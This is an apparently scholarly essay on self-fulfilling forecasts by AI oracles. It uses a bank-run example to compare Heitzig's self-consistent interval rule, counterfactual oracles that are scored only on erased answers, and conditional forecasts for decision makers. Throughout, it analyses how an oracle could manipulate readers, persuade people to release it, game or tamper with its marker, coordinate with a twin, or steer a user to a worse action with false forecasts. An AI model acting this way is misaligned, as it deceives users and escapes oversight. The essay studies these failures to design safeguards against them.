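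The oracle can build the answer by starting with the empty set and applying F repeatedly. For the bank, this gives {0.3}, then {0.3, 0.246}, then a set that also contains f(0.246) ≈ 0.195 and the reaction to printing both numbers together. The set can grow very quickly, with at most 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 members after the first five applications.

The numbers 0.3, 0.246, 0.195 and so on approach 0.1 without reaching it. If depositors responded only to the lower end of what they read, their reaction to the whole list would be 0.1, which is not on the list. Heitzig avoids this problem by allowing only closed sets, which contain their own limits. With this restriction, the steps converge on the least fixed point if f is continuous.

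### The interval for the bank

Ordinary readers can't do much with an irregular scatter of probabilities, so Heitzig suggests allowing only intervals. These also form a complete lattice. The operator now returns the smallest closed interval that covers all the reactions, and the least fixed point is easy to calculate under two conditions:

- The reaction to a single number is continuous and never falls as the number rises.
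- Printing an interval never produces a chance outside the range of reactions to the individual numbers in it. Heitzig calls this the no-overshoot condition.

The theorem says that the answer is then the interval between the baseline and the number reached by repeated updating from the baseline.

In the newspaper example, updating from 0.3 leads to 0.1, so the answer is [0.1, 0.3] and the newspaper prints "between 10 and 30 per cent". The reaction function dips slightly for reports below about 0.007, but this doesn't affect the answer because the calculation never goes below 0.1. We have to assume the no-overshoot condition because the original example covers only single numbers.

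The oracle can also do the calculation in whole percentages if it always rounds the interval outwards, which ensures that the printed interval contains the exact one. The lower end then falls from 0.30 to 0.24, 0.19, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.10, and stops there. Heitzig proves that a similar method works for questions with more outcomes, where the answer is a region instead of an interval.

After the paper prints "between 10 and 30 per cent", the no-overshoot condition implies that the chance of a run is between 0.1 and 0.246. The forecast is therefore correct, but the chance can no longer fall between 0.246 and 0.3. The forecast covers that range because the rule includes the case where the oracle gives no answer.

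### How much depends on the baseline

The same depositors would get very different forecasts if the baseline were different.

| Baseline | Printed interval | Chance of a run once printed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.246 |
| 0.59 | 0.1 to 0.59 | 0.1 to 0.588 |
| 0.61 | 0.61 to 0.9 | 0.612 to 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 to 0.95 | 0.9 to 0.928 |

Raising the baseline from 0.59 to 0.61 turns a vague but possibly calming forecast into one that makes a run likely. This jump isn't necessarily a flaw, since the depositors really do have a tipping point at 0.6. But it means the oracle must estimate the baseline precisely near 0.6, where the stakes are highest.

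The definition of the baseline matters too, because Heitzig's empty answer could alarm depositors. If the chance of a run were 0.61 after a blank space in the newspaper, but 0.3 if nobody had asked the oracle, the rule would print 0.61 to 0.9 for a bank that started out fairly safe.

Heitzig rightly rejects the alternative of running the interval from the baseline to the nearest stable fixed point, because it fails its own test of consistency. With a baseline of 0.55, the nearest stable fixed point is 0.9, so the interval would be 0.55 to 0.9. But a report of 0.55 leads to a chance of about 0.538, which is outside the interval, and further updating leads down to 0.1.

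### A startup that could have succeeded

The least fixed point happens to suit the bank, because the bank's baseline lies on the safe side of the tipping point. In Heitzig's worked example, it doesn't suit the founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. With no answer, the chance is 0.4. The accurate single-number reports are 0.1 (the least fixed point), 0.8 (the tipping point) and 0.9.

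If the oracle reports a set, she reacts to the middle of its range but finds a wide range unsettling, which pulls the outcome back towards 0.4. For a range with midpoint m and width w, the chance of success is

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) × g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4,

where g(m) is the chance after a single-number report of m.

Updating from 0.4 lowers the prediction. Without the restriction to intervals, the least answer consists of everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus isolated points between there and 0.4. It includes the pessimistic fixed point but not 0.8 or 0.9. The isolated points appear because the founder's dislike of wide ranges breaks the no-overshoot condition.

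Heitzig also offers an even-handed variant, which is the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and all the accurate single numbers. For the founder, this set is [0.10, 0.90].

| Report to the founder | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|
| No answer | 0.40 |
| The least answer, from 0.10 up to 0.40 with gaps | about 0.22 |
| The even-handed answer, 0.10 to 0.90 | about 0.41 |
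| 0.9 | 0.90 |

By Heitzig's formula, the least answer almost halves her chance of success compared with silence. The even-handed answer leaves her chance unchanged but gives her almost no information. An oracle that said "90 per cent" would have been exactly right.

For the interval version, Heitzig defends leaving out distant fixed points by arguing that someone who honestly starts from the baseline will never reach them. This is true of someone who updates step by step, but the oracle could announce 0.9 and the founder would go from 0.4 to 0.9 at once. The better defence is that an oracle that announces 0.9 to founders and 0.1 to depositors is choosing outcomes. Someone has to decide that startups should succeed and banks should not fail, and Heitzig's rule is designed to work without that decision.

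The even-handed variant would print "between 10 and 90 per cent" for the bank. It is hard to guess how depositors would interpret this. If they responded to the midpoint, the chance of a run would be about 0.48, compared with about 0.16 for "between 10 and 30 per cent". If they responded to the higher figure, it would be 0.9, compared with 0.246 for the narrower range.

### Wide answers and the choice of lattice

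A set can be wide even when only one prediction is self-consistent. If depositors only half believe the newspaper, the one accurate report is about 0.249. Under Heitzig's rule, the newspaper would still print 0.249 to 0.3, because the rule always includes the baseline. The loss of precision is small here, but it has no benefit, since the oracle had no discretion to remove.

The central bank that lends only if the paper puts the chance of a run at 50 per cent or more is the other extreme. No single number is accurate here, and the method's appeal is that it still gives an answer. If the paper prints nothing, no loan arrives and a run is certain, so the set must contain 1. If it prints 1, the loan arrives and there is no run, so the set must also contain 0. The smallest suitable interval is therefore 0 to 1. Heitzig points out that the rule gives this uninformative answer only when every strongly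 self-consistent answer is equally uninformative, so readers still learn something about the question. But they would learn much more if the newspaper printed what would follow from each forecast.

The construction also works for quantities other than probabilities, such as the amount given by the donor who always writes a cheque for a pound less than predicted. Starting from £1,000,000 and subtracting a pound at a time leads to zero, so the answer is "between nothing and a million pounds". This answer no longer commits you to £0, but the range is too wide to be much use as a forecast.

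The answer also depends on which sets the designer allows. Suppose depositors respond only to the lowest number in the report. If the oracle may use any closed set, the least answer is the list 0.3, 0.246, 0.195 and so on, together with its limit, 0.1. This set leaves out 0.2. If the oracle may use only intervals, the least answer is everything from 0.1 to 0.3, including 0.2. Neither answer is more accurate. Intervals are clearly better for newspaper readers, but that is a judgement about communication and doesn't follow from the theorem.

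### Reactions that nobody observes

To find the interval, the oracle needs to know what would happen if the paper printed 0.3, 0.246, 0.195 and so on. But the paper will print none of these, and the oracle can observe only the reaction to the printed report. Heitzig lists how to estimate reactions to the unprinted reports as an open question.

Heitzig suggests using a neural network to predict the chance of a run for any hypothetical report, and a separate search to find the answer from these predictions. The network's prediction for the report that appeared is scored with an ordinary proper scoring rule, so nobody has to invent a scoring rule for sets. The developer must also make sure that training never rewards the network for steering the search towards a particular fixed point.

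This removes the reward for steering, but the network keeps some ability to steer. Suppose it wrongly predicts that a report of 0.3 would lead to a 0.7 chance of a run. The search then moves from 0.3 to 0.7 and then to 0.9, and the paper prints "between 30 and 90 per cent". The network's score depends only on how well it predicts the reaction to that interval, so its mistake about 0.3 changes the forecast without lowering its score.

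A network with no reason to make this mistake may never make it. Errors about reports that did appear would also often carry over to similar reports, where training could correct them. To check directly, the paper would occasionally have to print some of the other reports. Each would be a public forecast about a real bank, and some could start a run.

### Choosing the rule in advance

Once the designer has fixed the rule and the network has made its predictions, the oracle has nothing left to decide. Heitzig's rule is also neutral in a stronger sense, because it treats a run and the absence of a run alike. If the newspaper instead forecast the chance of no run, the answer would be 0.7 to 0.9, which is equivalent to the original forecast. The exponential scoring rule is not neutral in this sense, because it always favours one of the two outcomes.

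But fixing a rule in advance doesn't require that neutrality. The rule "print the accurate report with the lowest chance of a run" is just as fixed and easy to audit, and it leaves the oracle as little choice. Unlike Heitzig's rule, it makes the preferred outcome explicit. For a question about a single bank, where nearly everyone agrees that a run is bad, this rule seems better, provided the oracle can estimate the reaction well enough to apply it. Heitzig's rule is better when an oracle must answer thousands of questions whose good and bad outcomes nobody has labelled.

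The designer still has to choose between the least answer and the even-handed one, which Heitzig calls a real modelling decision. The designer also picks the lattice and defines what counts as no answer. These decisions have predictable effects. The least answer tends to keep people on whichever side of a tipping point they started on, so it protects banks that are fairly safe and holds back startups that are struggling. A designer who adopts the rule knowing this has made a choice about outcomes, though a much less specific one than an oracle could make after seeing the question.

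## Counterfactual oracles and the world where nobody reads the answer

Heitzig's rule fixes in advance which prediction the oracle announces. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) changes the scoring instead. Its design, called a counterfactual oracle, earns a score only when nobody reads its answer. Readers' reactions then can't affect the score, so the oracle gains nothing by steering them.

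Armstrong and O'Rourke make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They suppose the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it would get the highest possible reward by escaping human control, and that at least one answer it could give would persuade someone to release it. The oracle would be safe but useless if people always switched it off and never read its answers, so their design hides only a few answers, chosen at random.

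### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

At the newspaper, the procedure would go like this:

- Each Monday, the oracle writes down a probability p that there will be a run.
- A random device then decides whether to erase the answer. Suppose it does so one week in twenty.
- If the device doesn't erase the answer, the operators give the oracle a reward of zero and switch it off. Only then does the paper print p.
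- If the device does erase it, no person ever sees p. An automatic marker stores the number, waits to see whether there is a run, and gives the oracle its score under a strictly proper rule.

Let E be the erasure event, let I_E be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let F be 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't. The oracle's reward is

R = I_E × S(F, p),

where S is now the score for a single outcome. The expected reward is the probability of erasure multiplied by the expected score given erasure. The probability of erasure is the same for every p, so it doesn't affect which report is best. And since nobody reads an erased answer, the chance of a run after an erasure doesn't depend on what the oracle wrote:

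E(F | E, p) = E(F | E).

This again keeps the chance of the event fixed while the report varies, as strict propriety requires. The best report is therefore E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. The same argument works for quantities such as a company's profit, with a scoring rule based on squared error.

The table shows the oracle's expected quadratic scores when depositors read every forecast and its expected scores in erased weeks. We assume that an erased week is just like a week with no forecast, so the chance of a run is 0.3.

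| Report p | Score if depositors read it | Score in an erased week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.838 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.820 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.623 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.520 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.820 | −0.14 |
| 1 | 0.892 | −0.40 |

The exaggerated report of 1 is best in the middle column and worst in the last. The counterfactual oracle reports 0.3. The paper prints that number in nineteen weeks out of twenty, and in those weeks the chance of a run falls to 0.246.

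The oracle no longer gains anything by giving an answer that would persuade someone to release it. In a week when the answer is erased, no person reads it, and in any other week the oracle has already received a reward of zero. But this holds only if the oracle optimizes solely for its reward on the current question and the marker cannot be manipulated. Any attempt to cheat would target the marker, because only the marker still reads erased answers.

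The chance of erasure must also be the same whatever the answer is. Suppose an editor cancelled the erasure of any forecast above 0.5 so that the public would see a serious warning. If the chance of a run were really 0.9, an honest report would never be erased and would always score zero. A report of 0.5 would score 0.5 whenever the device erased it, so the oracle would score higher by understating the danger.

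The marker must be able to check the answers to the questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. A single erasure can cover many questions, though, because the marker can add up the scores.

### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by having a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the predictions, the profits are 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people see them, investors and customers react, and each company's profit becomes 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the prediction.

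Suppose a company would make a profit of 6 if the oracle said nothing. The counterfactual oracle predicts 6, but once people read this prediction, the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The self-consistent prediction x satisfies x = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6x, so x = 10.5.

The network learned only from erased predictions. Its squared error on those went to zero, but its error on the predictions that people read did not. When people read a correct prediction of the profit a company would make if nobody read it, the actual profit is always 30 per cent higher. Even a perfectly trained network would therefore have a mean squared error of about 19 across the 26 companies on the predictions people read. More training wouldn't reduce this error, because the network has already learned to predict the unread profit, which is all it is rewarded for.

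The experiment confirms the algebra but doesn't test the safety claim. A network this small, which sees only a label for each company, couldn't have planned to manipulate investors under any scoring scheme.

### Four designs on one reaction curve

In a 2019 simulation, Armstrong compared the counterfactual oracle with three other designs. Each oracle predicts a number between −5 and 5, and the average outcome depends on the prediction x:

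- 2x + 2 if x is at most −1
- x + 1 if x is between −1 and 1
- −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 if x is at least 1

The curve has two fixed points. The one at −2 is unstable under repeated updating, because the slope there is 2, and the one at 4 is stable. Outcomes also vary randomly around the average. Their standard deviation is 0 for predictions below −2.5, 1 for predictions from −2.5 to 1, and equal to the prediction above 1. Armstrong added a tiny region around 2.5 where the error is zero, to represent an answer that gets a perfect score by hacking the system or tricking a person.

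The first design ignores its own influence. It starts with a random prediction and then predicts the average of the outcomes so far. Two others account for their influence by trying each available answer for a while and then settling on the one with the lowest average error. One can choose only whole numbers, and the other can choose any multiple of 0.1. A random device replaces the counterfactual oracle's prediction with 0 on a tenth of turns, and the oracle learns only from those turns. Each run lasted 10,000 turns.

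| Design | Final prediction | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence | 4 in 69.3% of runs | 16 |
| Ignores its influence | −5 in 30.7% of runs | 9 |
| Chooses among 11 whole numbers | −2 in 50.3% of runs | 1 |
| Chooses among 11 whole numbers | −3 in 49.7% of runs | 1 |
| Chooses among 101 numbers | 2.5 | 0, by cheating |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 1 if erased, 2 if read |

The oracle that ignored its influence did worse after it had settled than while it was still learning. About 70 per cent of the range lies above the unstable point at −2, and predictions that start above it drift up to 4, where outcomes are the most erratic. Predictions that start below −2 fall to the lower limit.

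The whole-number oracle had two equally good answers. A prediction of −2 is right on average, but the outcome varies randomly around it, while a prediction of −3 always leads to −4 and so is wrong by exactly 1. Without the cheat, the best of the 101 answers would have been −2.5, which always leads to −3. That isn't a fixed point either, but it scores best because it makes the outcome predictable, as happens with the bank under the usual scoring rules.

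The counterfactual oracle did not use the cheat because the cheat works only if people read the prediction. The average outcome after a 0 is 1, so the oracle learned to predict 1. When people read that prediction, the average outcome is 2. Armstrong gives the oracle's final error as 0, but this leaves out the random variation, which adds 1 to the error whatever the oracle predicts.

These numbers come from a curve that Armstrong drew to show the different behaviours, so they are little evidence of which design would be more accurate in practice. But they show how much the counterfactual oracle's prediction depends on what people receive in place of an erased answer. If the device had replaced the prediction with 4, the oracle would have learned to predict 4.

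### What makes the unread forecast true

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction. Armstrong (2019) argues in a follow-up post, *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, that such a prediction is easier to interpret than a self-consistent one because its definition isn't circular. Someone who doesn't know how readers react has no idea what a self-consistent prediction might be.

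But if the future is open, it is unclear what makes a claim about the unread world true. Suppose the paper prints 0.3 on Monday and there is no run on Tuesday. Would there have been a run if nobody had read the forecast?

Khaitovich (2021), in *Counterfactuals in Branching Time*, combines the tree model of time with Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis's standard analysis of counterfactuals. On that analysis, "if A were the case, B would be" is true if B is true in all the A-worlds (worlds where A is true) most similar to the actual one. Khaitovich replaces worlds with moment-history pairs. The counterfactual is then true at a given pair if B is true at all the most similar pairs where A is true.

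A counterfactual's truth also depends on which pairs are compared. In Khaitovich's example, Aristotle debates Berkeley, and the winner debates Chrysippus. Aristotle wins, and during the next round a fan says, "If Chrysippus were debating Berkeley, he would win." If the comparison covers only histories that pass through the present moment, none of them contains that debate, so the sentence is vacuously true. If it covers what is happening at the same time on other branches, the sentence is true if the branch where Chrysippus beats Berkeley is more similar to the actual one than the branch where he loses. Khaitovich builds neither restriction into the logic, because ordinary counterfactuals are too varied.

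None of this work discusses forecasts, but it applies directly to them. Once the paper is out, no history through the present moment contains an erasure, so on the narrow comparison "if nobody had read it, there would have been a run" and "if nobody had read it, there would have been no run" are both true. The wider comparison includes the branch where the device erased the forecast, which splits again into histories with a run on Tuesday and histories without one. If these are equally similar to what actually happened, both sentences are false.

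If the erased history without a run counts as more similar to the actual world because no run in fact occurred, then the claim about the unread world depends on how depositors reacted to the forecast they did read. The design is meant to exclude that dependence.

A claim about chances avoids this problem. "If the device had erased the forecast, the chance of a run would have been 0.3" is about the chance right after the erasure, which is the same on every history through that moment. The claim can therefore be true even though nothing settles whether a run would have happened.

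It also matters how the unread world comes about. Khaitovich borrows a distinction between "plain" counterfactuals, which concern only concepts, and "historical" ones, which concern another course of events. Someone who says "if I were three metres tall, I would be the tallest person in the world" may be right about the concept. But in a history that produced people of that height, three metres might be average. Likewise, nobody might read the newspaper's forecast because the presses broke down, or because the bank's failure had already closed the city. The random device gives a much closer alternative, in which everything up to noon on Monday is the same and only the draw differs.

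### Turning a counterfactual into an event

In an erased week, the condition in the oracle's report is met, so the report isn't counterfactual. The oracle gives a 0.3 chance of a run if nobody reads the report, nobody reads it, and on Tuesday the marker finds out whether there was a run. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes the design as a coin toss between a mode in which people read the answer and a mode in which the system can earn a reward, so the system is unable to influence the world whenever it has an incentive to do so.

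In the other nineteen weeks the report is printed, so its forecast of what would have happened if nobody had read it can't be tested. The only evidence that the printed forecasts are good comes from the erased ones, much as a randomised trial uses untreated patients to estimate what would have happened to the treated ones without treatment. This works for averages because the draw that decides which forecasts are erased doesn't depend on the state of the bank. It can't show that any particular printed forecast was right.

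Other versions of the design never actually erase an answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the oracle with a "twin network", which models both the actual world and one where nobody reads the answer, and makes the reward depend only on the unread world. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the model that the oracle uses for planning. People can then read every answer, but without weeks in which answers are really erased, they can't check whether the model is wrong about the unread world.

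More recent proposals involve more counterfactuals. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose asking their system how likely an event would be if the system gave the answer q, for several values of q. They say getting accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem. An erasure provides a check only on the case with no answer.

### The wrong world

Heitzig objects that the question's premise, "assuming I never learn this", is false, because someone who asks an oracle a question knows that they will read the answer. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the oracle has described a different world from the one they are in.

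In the bank example, the forecast is wrong by 5.4 percentage points once people have read it. The error can be much larger when the central bank lends only if the paper puts the chance of a run at 50 per cent or more. With no forecast there is no loan and a run is certain, so the counterfactual oracle reports 1. When the paper prints that forecast, the central bank lends and there is no run, so the forecast is wrong by 100 percentage points, the largest error possible.

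*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its predictions to be self-defeating. For example, a central banker deciding whether to step in needs to know what will happen if nobody does. But 0.3 is the wrong number for a depositor deciding whether to join the queue, who needs to know how likely a run is now that everyone has read the prediction.

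So Heitzig's objection holds for depositors but not for central bankers. An honest newspaper could at least print the forecast as "30 per cent, if nobody had read this." Depositors might not react to that as they would to a bare "30 per cent", so the figure of 0.246 depends on them taking the number at face value. Heitzig proposes reporting a set that allows for the reaction, while Bengio and colleagues would model the published answer as an intervention.

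An easier remedy is to have another counterfactual oracle predict the chance of a run, given that the paper has printed 0.3. Its prediction would be 0.246, which the bank's managers could use as long as they kept it private. If the paper printed that number too, the chance of a run would change again. Many such corrections would amount to repeated updating from the baseline, which leads to 0.1.

For some questions, the best answer is the same whether or not people hear it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this condition "top answer preserving" and define it for an oracle that must choose from a short list of safe answers. The answer with the highest expected reward when the oracle stays silent must also have the highest expected reward when the oracle announces it. If the condition holds, such an oracle would give the same answer as a counterfactual one, even if people always read its answers.

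The bank's question fails this test even with only two possible answers. Suppose the oracle may say "run" or "no run" and earns 1 for being right, and depositors treat "run" as a report of 1 and "no run" as a report of 0. If nobody hears the answer, "no run" is right 70 per cent of the time and "run" 30 per cent. If everybody hears it, "no run" is right 91.9 per cent of the time and "run" 94.6 per cent. The limited oracle would therefore say "run", even though the bank would probably have been fine if nobody had heard an answer.

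Armstrong suggests measuring the oracle's influence by comparing its prediction when it assumes erasure with its prediction when it doesn't. For the bank, it would predict 0.3 with that assumption and 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 without it, and the gap would show that the forecast affects the outcome. But the two predictions can match even when the forecast does affect the outcome. If the baseline were 0.6, both could be 0.6, and the bank would be exactly at its tipping point.

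*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also considers questions that assume the answer has no influence, and it adds a separate check in which a second copy of the AI judges whether showing people the answer might cause harm. The check doesn't alter the answer or make it right for depositors who read it, but it could stop the newspaper from printing a number that would start a panic.

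### When other oracles are still in print

Erasing one oracle's answer doesn't help if people read another's. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle could anticipate this, and would then predict what happens when people read the second oracle's answer. In their notation, it would report E(F | E₁) instead of the intended E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value given that nobody reads either answer.

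A newspaper could follow this rule and still have competitors. Suppose two papers each use a counterfactual oracle, and each erases its own forecast one week in a hundred, independently of the other. Assume that depositors react in the same way to a number whether they see it in one paper or both. When one paper's forecast is erased, depositors can nearly always read the other's. If both oracles report p and both are accurate in their own erased weeks, then

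p = 0.99 × f(p) + 0.01 × 0.3.

This has three solutions, at about 0.10, 0.61 and 0.88, close to the original fixed points. If both papers print 0.88, each oracle is accurate whenever it is scored, and neither can raise its expected score by changing its report. The bank then has an 88 per cent chance of a run, up from 30 per cent with no forecasts, even though neither oracle tried to influence anyone. If the oracles learn by repeated updating, they will end up near 0.10 when they start at the baseline, but near 0.88 when they start above 0.61, as they might during a scare.

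Erasing forecasts more often helps. If each paper erased one forecast in twenty, the two higher solutions would disappear and both oracles would report about 0.12. The papers could solve the problem completely by sharing a random device and erasing their forecasts in the same weeks. Both oracles would then report 0.3. This would require the rival papers to cooperate and to include anyone else whose forecasts depositors read.

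Another problem arises if the two oracles run the same program and use evidential decision theory. Each would treat its own report as evidence of what the other paper is about to print. An oracle can't affect its score by influencing depositors with its own report, but it would expect its twin's matching report to influence them. Under the quadratic rule its best report would again be 1, with an expected score of 0.88 in an erased week, compared with 0.82 for a report of 0.1. A shared random device would prevent this too, because the twin's report would go unread in the same weeks.

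### Erased worlds that aren't normal

The design assumes that an erased week is like an ordinary week without a forecast. But a blank space on the front page could alarm depositors, just as Heitzig's empty answer could. The oracle would then learn to predict the alarmed reaction, and the paper would print that prediction in all the other weeks. It would be safer to fill the space with something dull, such as a forecast by the paper's own economists. The oracle would then predict what would happen if people read the economists' forecast instead of its own, which is arguably a more useful baseline than silence.

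A sophisticated oracle might also draw strange conclusions from the erasure itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that if the scenario in a question flatly contradicts the training data, probabilities conditional on that scenario are undefined, so any answer could seem valid. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers a related case, in which a model trained on data up to 2022 is asked about a world with a nuclear war in 2020. The model might treat this as a counterfactual, but it might also conclude that the world is fictional or that a deceptive AI has tampered with the evidence.

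Real erasures avoid the contradiction because the training data include them, but they can still be too rare. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that if people condition a model on an observation that is less likely to be real than to have been faked by a hostile AI, the model should mostly predict what that AI would do. The same reasoning applies to erasure. Suppose the oracle thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone has tampered with the equipment so that it always shows an erasure. If genuine erasures happen one time in a million, about 99 per cent of apparent erasures come from tampering, and the oracle's reward depends almost entirely on what happens in those cases. If genuine erasures happen one time in twenty, tampering accounts for about 0.2 per cent of apparent erasures.

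### How many answers to erase

Each erasure withholds an answer that someone wanted, but if erasures are rare, the oracle learns slowly, and so do the people checking it.

To tell with reasonable confidence whether the forecasts are lowering the chance of a run from 0.3 to 0.246, the paper's owners would need about 300 erased weeks, which would take about 115 years at one erasure in twenty. An oracle that answers thousands of similar questions could gather the data quickly, and Armstrong's simulated oracle needed only a tenth of its turns. But the influence of a prediction matters most in forecasts of bank runs, wars and epidemics, which have the fewest repetitions.

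Operators would probably do better to keep at least a small chance of erasure for every kind of question, even in emergencies, and to erase more often when losing the answer would do little harm. Exempting emergencies wouldn't give the oracle a reason to understate if the operators decided this before seeing the answer. But they would never score it in an emergency, so its forecasts in a crisis would rest on what it had learned in quieter times.

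### Answers that people do read

The reward never favours a self-fulfilling answer, but a capable model might still produce one. During training, it may learn to be accurate in general and infer that people will read most of its answers and react to them. Data on events that forecasts can't affect wouldn't distinguish this model from one that predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer.

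Erasure separates these two models, provided the device makes its draw after the oracle has answered. A model that predicted the actual future would take into account that depositors will probably read its forecast, and might report 0.1. In an erased week, that report earns 0.50 on average, compared with 0.58 for a report of 0.3, so training would push the model away from it. Reporting 1 to cause a run would lower the score far more.

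This protection disappears if the model can tell in advance which answers people will read. Those answers earn zero regardless of their content, so the score gives the model no reason either to manipulate its readers or to be honest with them. It could report 0.3 in erased weeks and anything at all in the others. The draw must therefore be unpredictable, which rules out a pseudorandom generator that a clever model could predict. In the version where the operators always tell the oracle to assume erasure, the oracle must also not notice that this message is usually false.

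Even with a perfect random draw, the correction comes late. If one forecast in twenty is erased, the newspaper will print nineteen on average before the marker scores one. A model that starts to report 1 will eventually score worse for it, but its first such report may already have caused a run.

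## Predictions conditional on what the user will do

A central banker can use a counterfactual oracle to learn how likely a run on a bank would be if nobody read the forecast. But she has to decide whether to lend to the bank, so she might prefer two forecasts, one assuming that she lends and one assuming that she refuses.

Suppose the oracle's report affects the bank only through the user's decision whether to lend. The chance of a run given a loan is then the same whatever the report was. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) calls such a target "forecast-invariant". No single probability was accurate for the central bank that lends only if the newspaper puts the chance of a run at 50 per cent or more. But if a loan always saves the bank, "a run is certain without a loan and impossible with one"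 is accurate whatever the central bank does. The paper gives a similar example, in which policymakers impose social distancing only if the forecast for Covid-19 cases is bad.

But the oracle now has a different kind of influence, because its forecasts determine which action the user takes. The outcome tests only the forecast for that action. If the central banker lends, nobody finds out what would have happened if she had refused.

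### Void bets

By convention, a conditional bet is void if its condition isn't met. When you bet that the home team will win if the match goes ahead, and rain stops the match, the bookmaker returns your stake. In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson suggested treating forecasts about decisions the same way. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes Hanson's "decision markets" as a set of prediction markets, one for each possible action, in which the organisers void every market except the one for the action they take.

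Rewarding an oracle whenever its conditional is true would be worse. Once the central bank has lent, "if it refuses, there will be a run" and "if it refuses, there will be no run" can both count as vacuously true, like the claims about an erasure that never happened, so the oracle could be rewarded for either.

Voiding the bet works for football because bettors don't control the weather. But an oracle that advises the central banker has some control over which of its bets will count. It can predict that lending would have terrible results, which ensures that she never lends and that the prediction is never scored.

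Boeken and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of correctness. A conditional forecast is observationally correct if it is right about every action the user might take after reading it, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the actions the user will not take. A score that ignores predictions about actions the user didn't take can directly reward only observational correctness.

### Steering the user to the worse action

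Suppose the bank has a 0.5 chance of surviving if the central bank lends and a 0.25 chance if it refuses. These probabilities come from a two-action example that the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm gave in 2010. The central banker takes whichever action has the higher reported chance of survival, and the oracle earns the logarithmic score for that action's forecast.

| Report for lending | Report for refusing | Action taken | True chance of survival | Expected score |
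|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Lend | 0.5 | 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | Refuse | 0.25 | 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562 |

The oracle scores higher by giving a false forecast for the loan, and doing so halves the bank's chance of survival. The false forecast doesn't lower its score because the loan never happens, and its forecast for the action taken is exactly right.

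The oracle's preference for predictable outcomes also appears here. The oracle can get the user to take any action by making pessimistic predictions about the alternatives, then report honestly on that action and earn G(q). It therefore picks the action with the highest G(q), while the central banker wants the highest q. Their choices always match only if G increases with q all the way from 0 to 1. A symmetric rule can't meet this condition because it treats survival and failure alike, which makes G(0.25) equal to G(0.75).

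Othman and Sandholm proved in general that if the user always takes the action that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule can both make honesty about that action strictly optimal and ensure that it really is the best one.

The harm could be much greater than in the bank example. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hypothetical intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 per cent chance with it. If the unit asks for a single number, the best-scoring answer is 70 per cent, which leads the unit to withhold the care. If it asks for a forecast for each option, the best-scoring answer is 90 per cent without extra care and a higher figure with it, so the patient still gets none. The oracle's expected squared error is then 0.09, compared with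 0.16 if it answers honestly and the patient gets the care.

So far we have assumed that the user chooses the action that looks best. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the forecasts could affect the choice in any way, the usual scoring rules can reward lies even about the action taken. This happens if the user takes the less predictable action whenever the forecasts are close to the truth.

### Taking every action some of the time

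One solution is to have the user choose an action at random, with a nonzero probability for every action, so that any of the forecasts might be tested. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues take this approach and let the probabilities depend on the forecasts. If the user takes an action that had probability d, the forecaster receives the ordinary score for that action's forecast, with the score divided by d.

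If the user takes an action with probability 0.1, the prediction for that action is scored only a tenth of the time, but its score is then multiplied by ten. The two effects cancel, so the expected total is the sum of the ordinary expected scores for all the actions and no longer depends on which action the user is likely to take.

Suppose the central banker takes the better-looking action with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1.

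| Expected score | Honest reports | Lending reported as 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Without dividing | −0.680 | −0.598 |
| Dividing by the action's probability | −1.255 | −1.479 |

Randomising alone isn't enough, because the lie still earns a higher expected score unless the central bank also divides the scores. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. Students will neglect any question that is unlikely to be marked, unless it carries proportionally more weight.

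The drawback is that the central bank must sometimes refuse a loan that it believes would help. Chen and colleagues prove that strict honesty about every action is impossible unless every action has some chance of happening. The chance can be small, but if it is one in a thousand, the central bank has to multiply the score for that action by a thousand, and the amount it might owe grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. They also doubt that anyone would believe a decision maker who threatened to take the worse action. Their example is a manager who would have to be willing to hire the slower of two software developers. If the oracle expects the central bank to give in and lend, it has no reason to be honest about what would happen if the bank refused.

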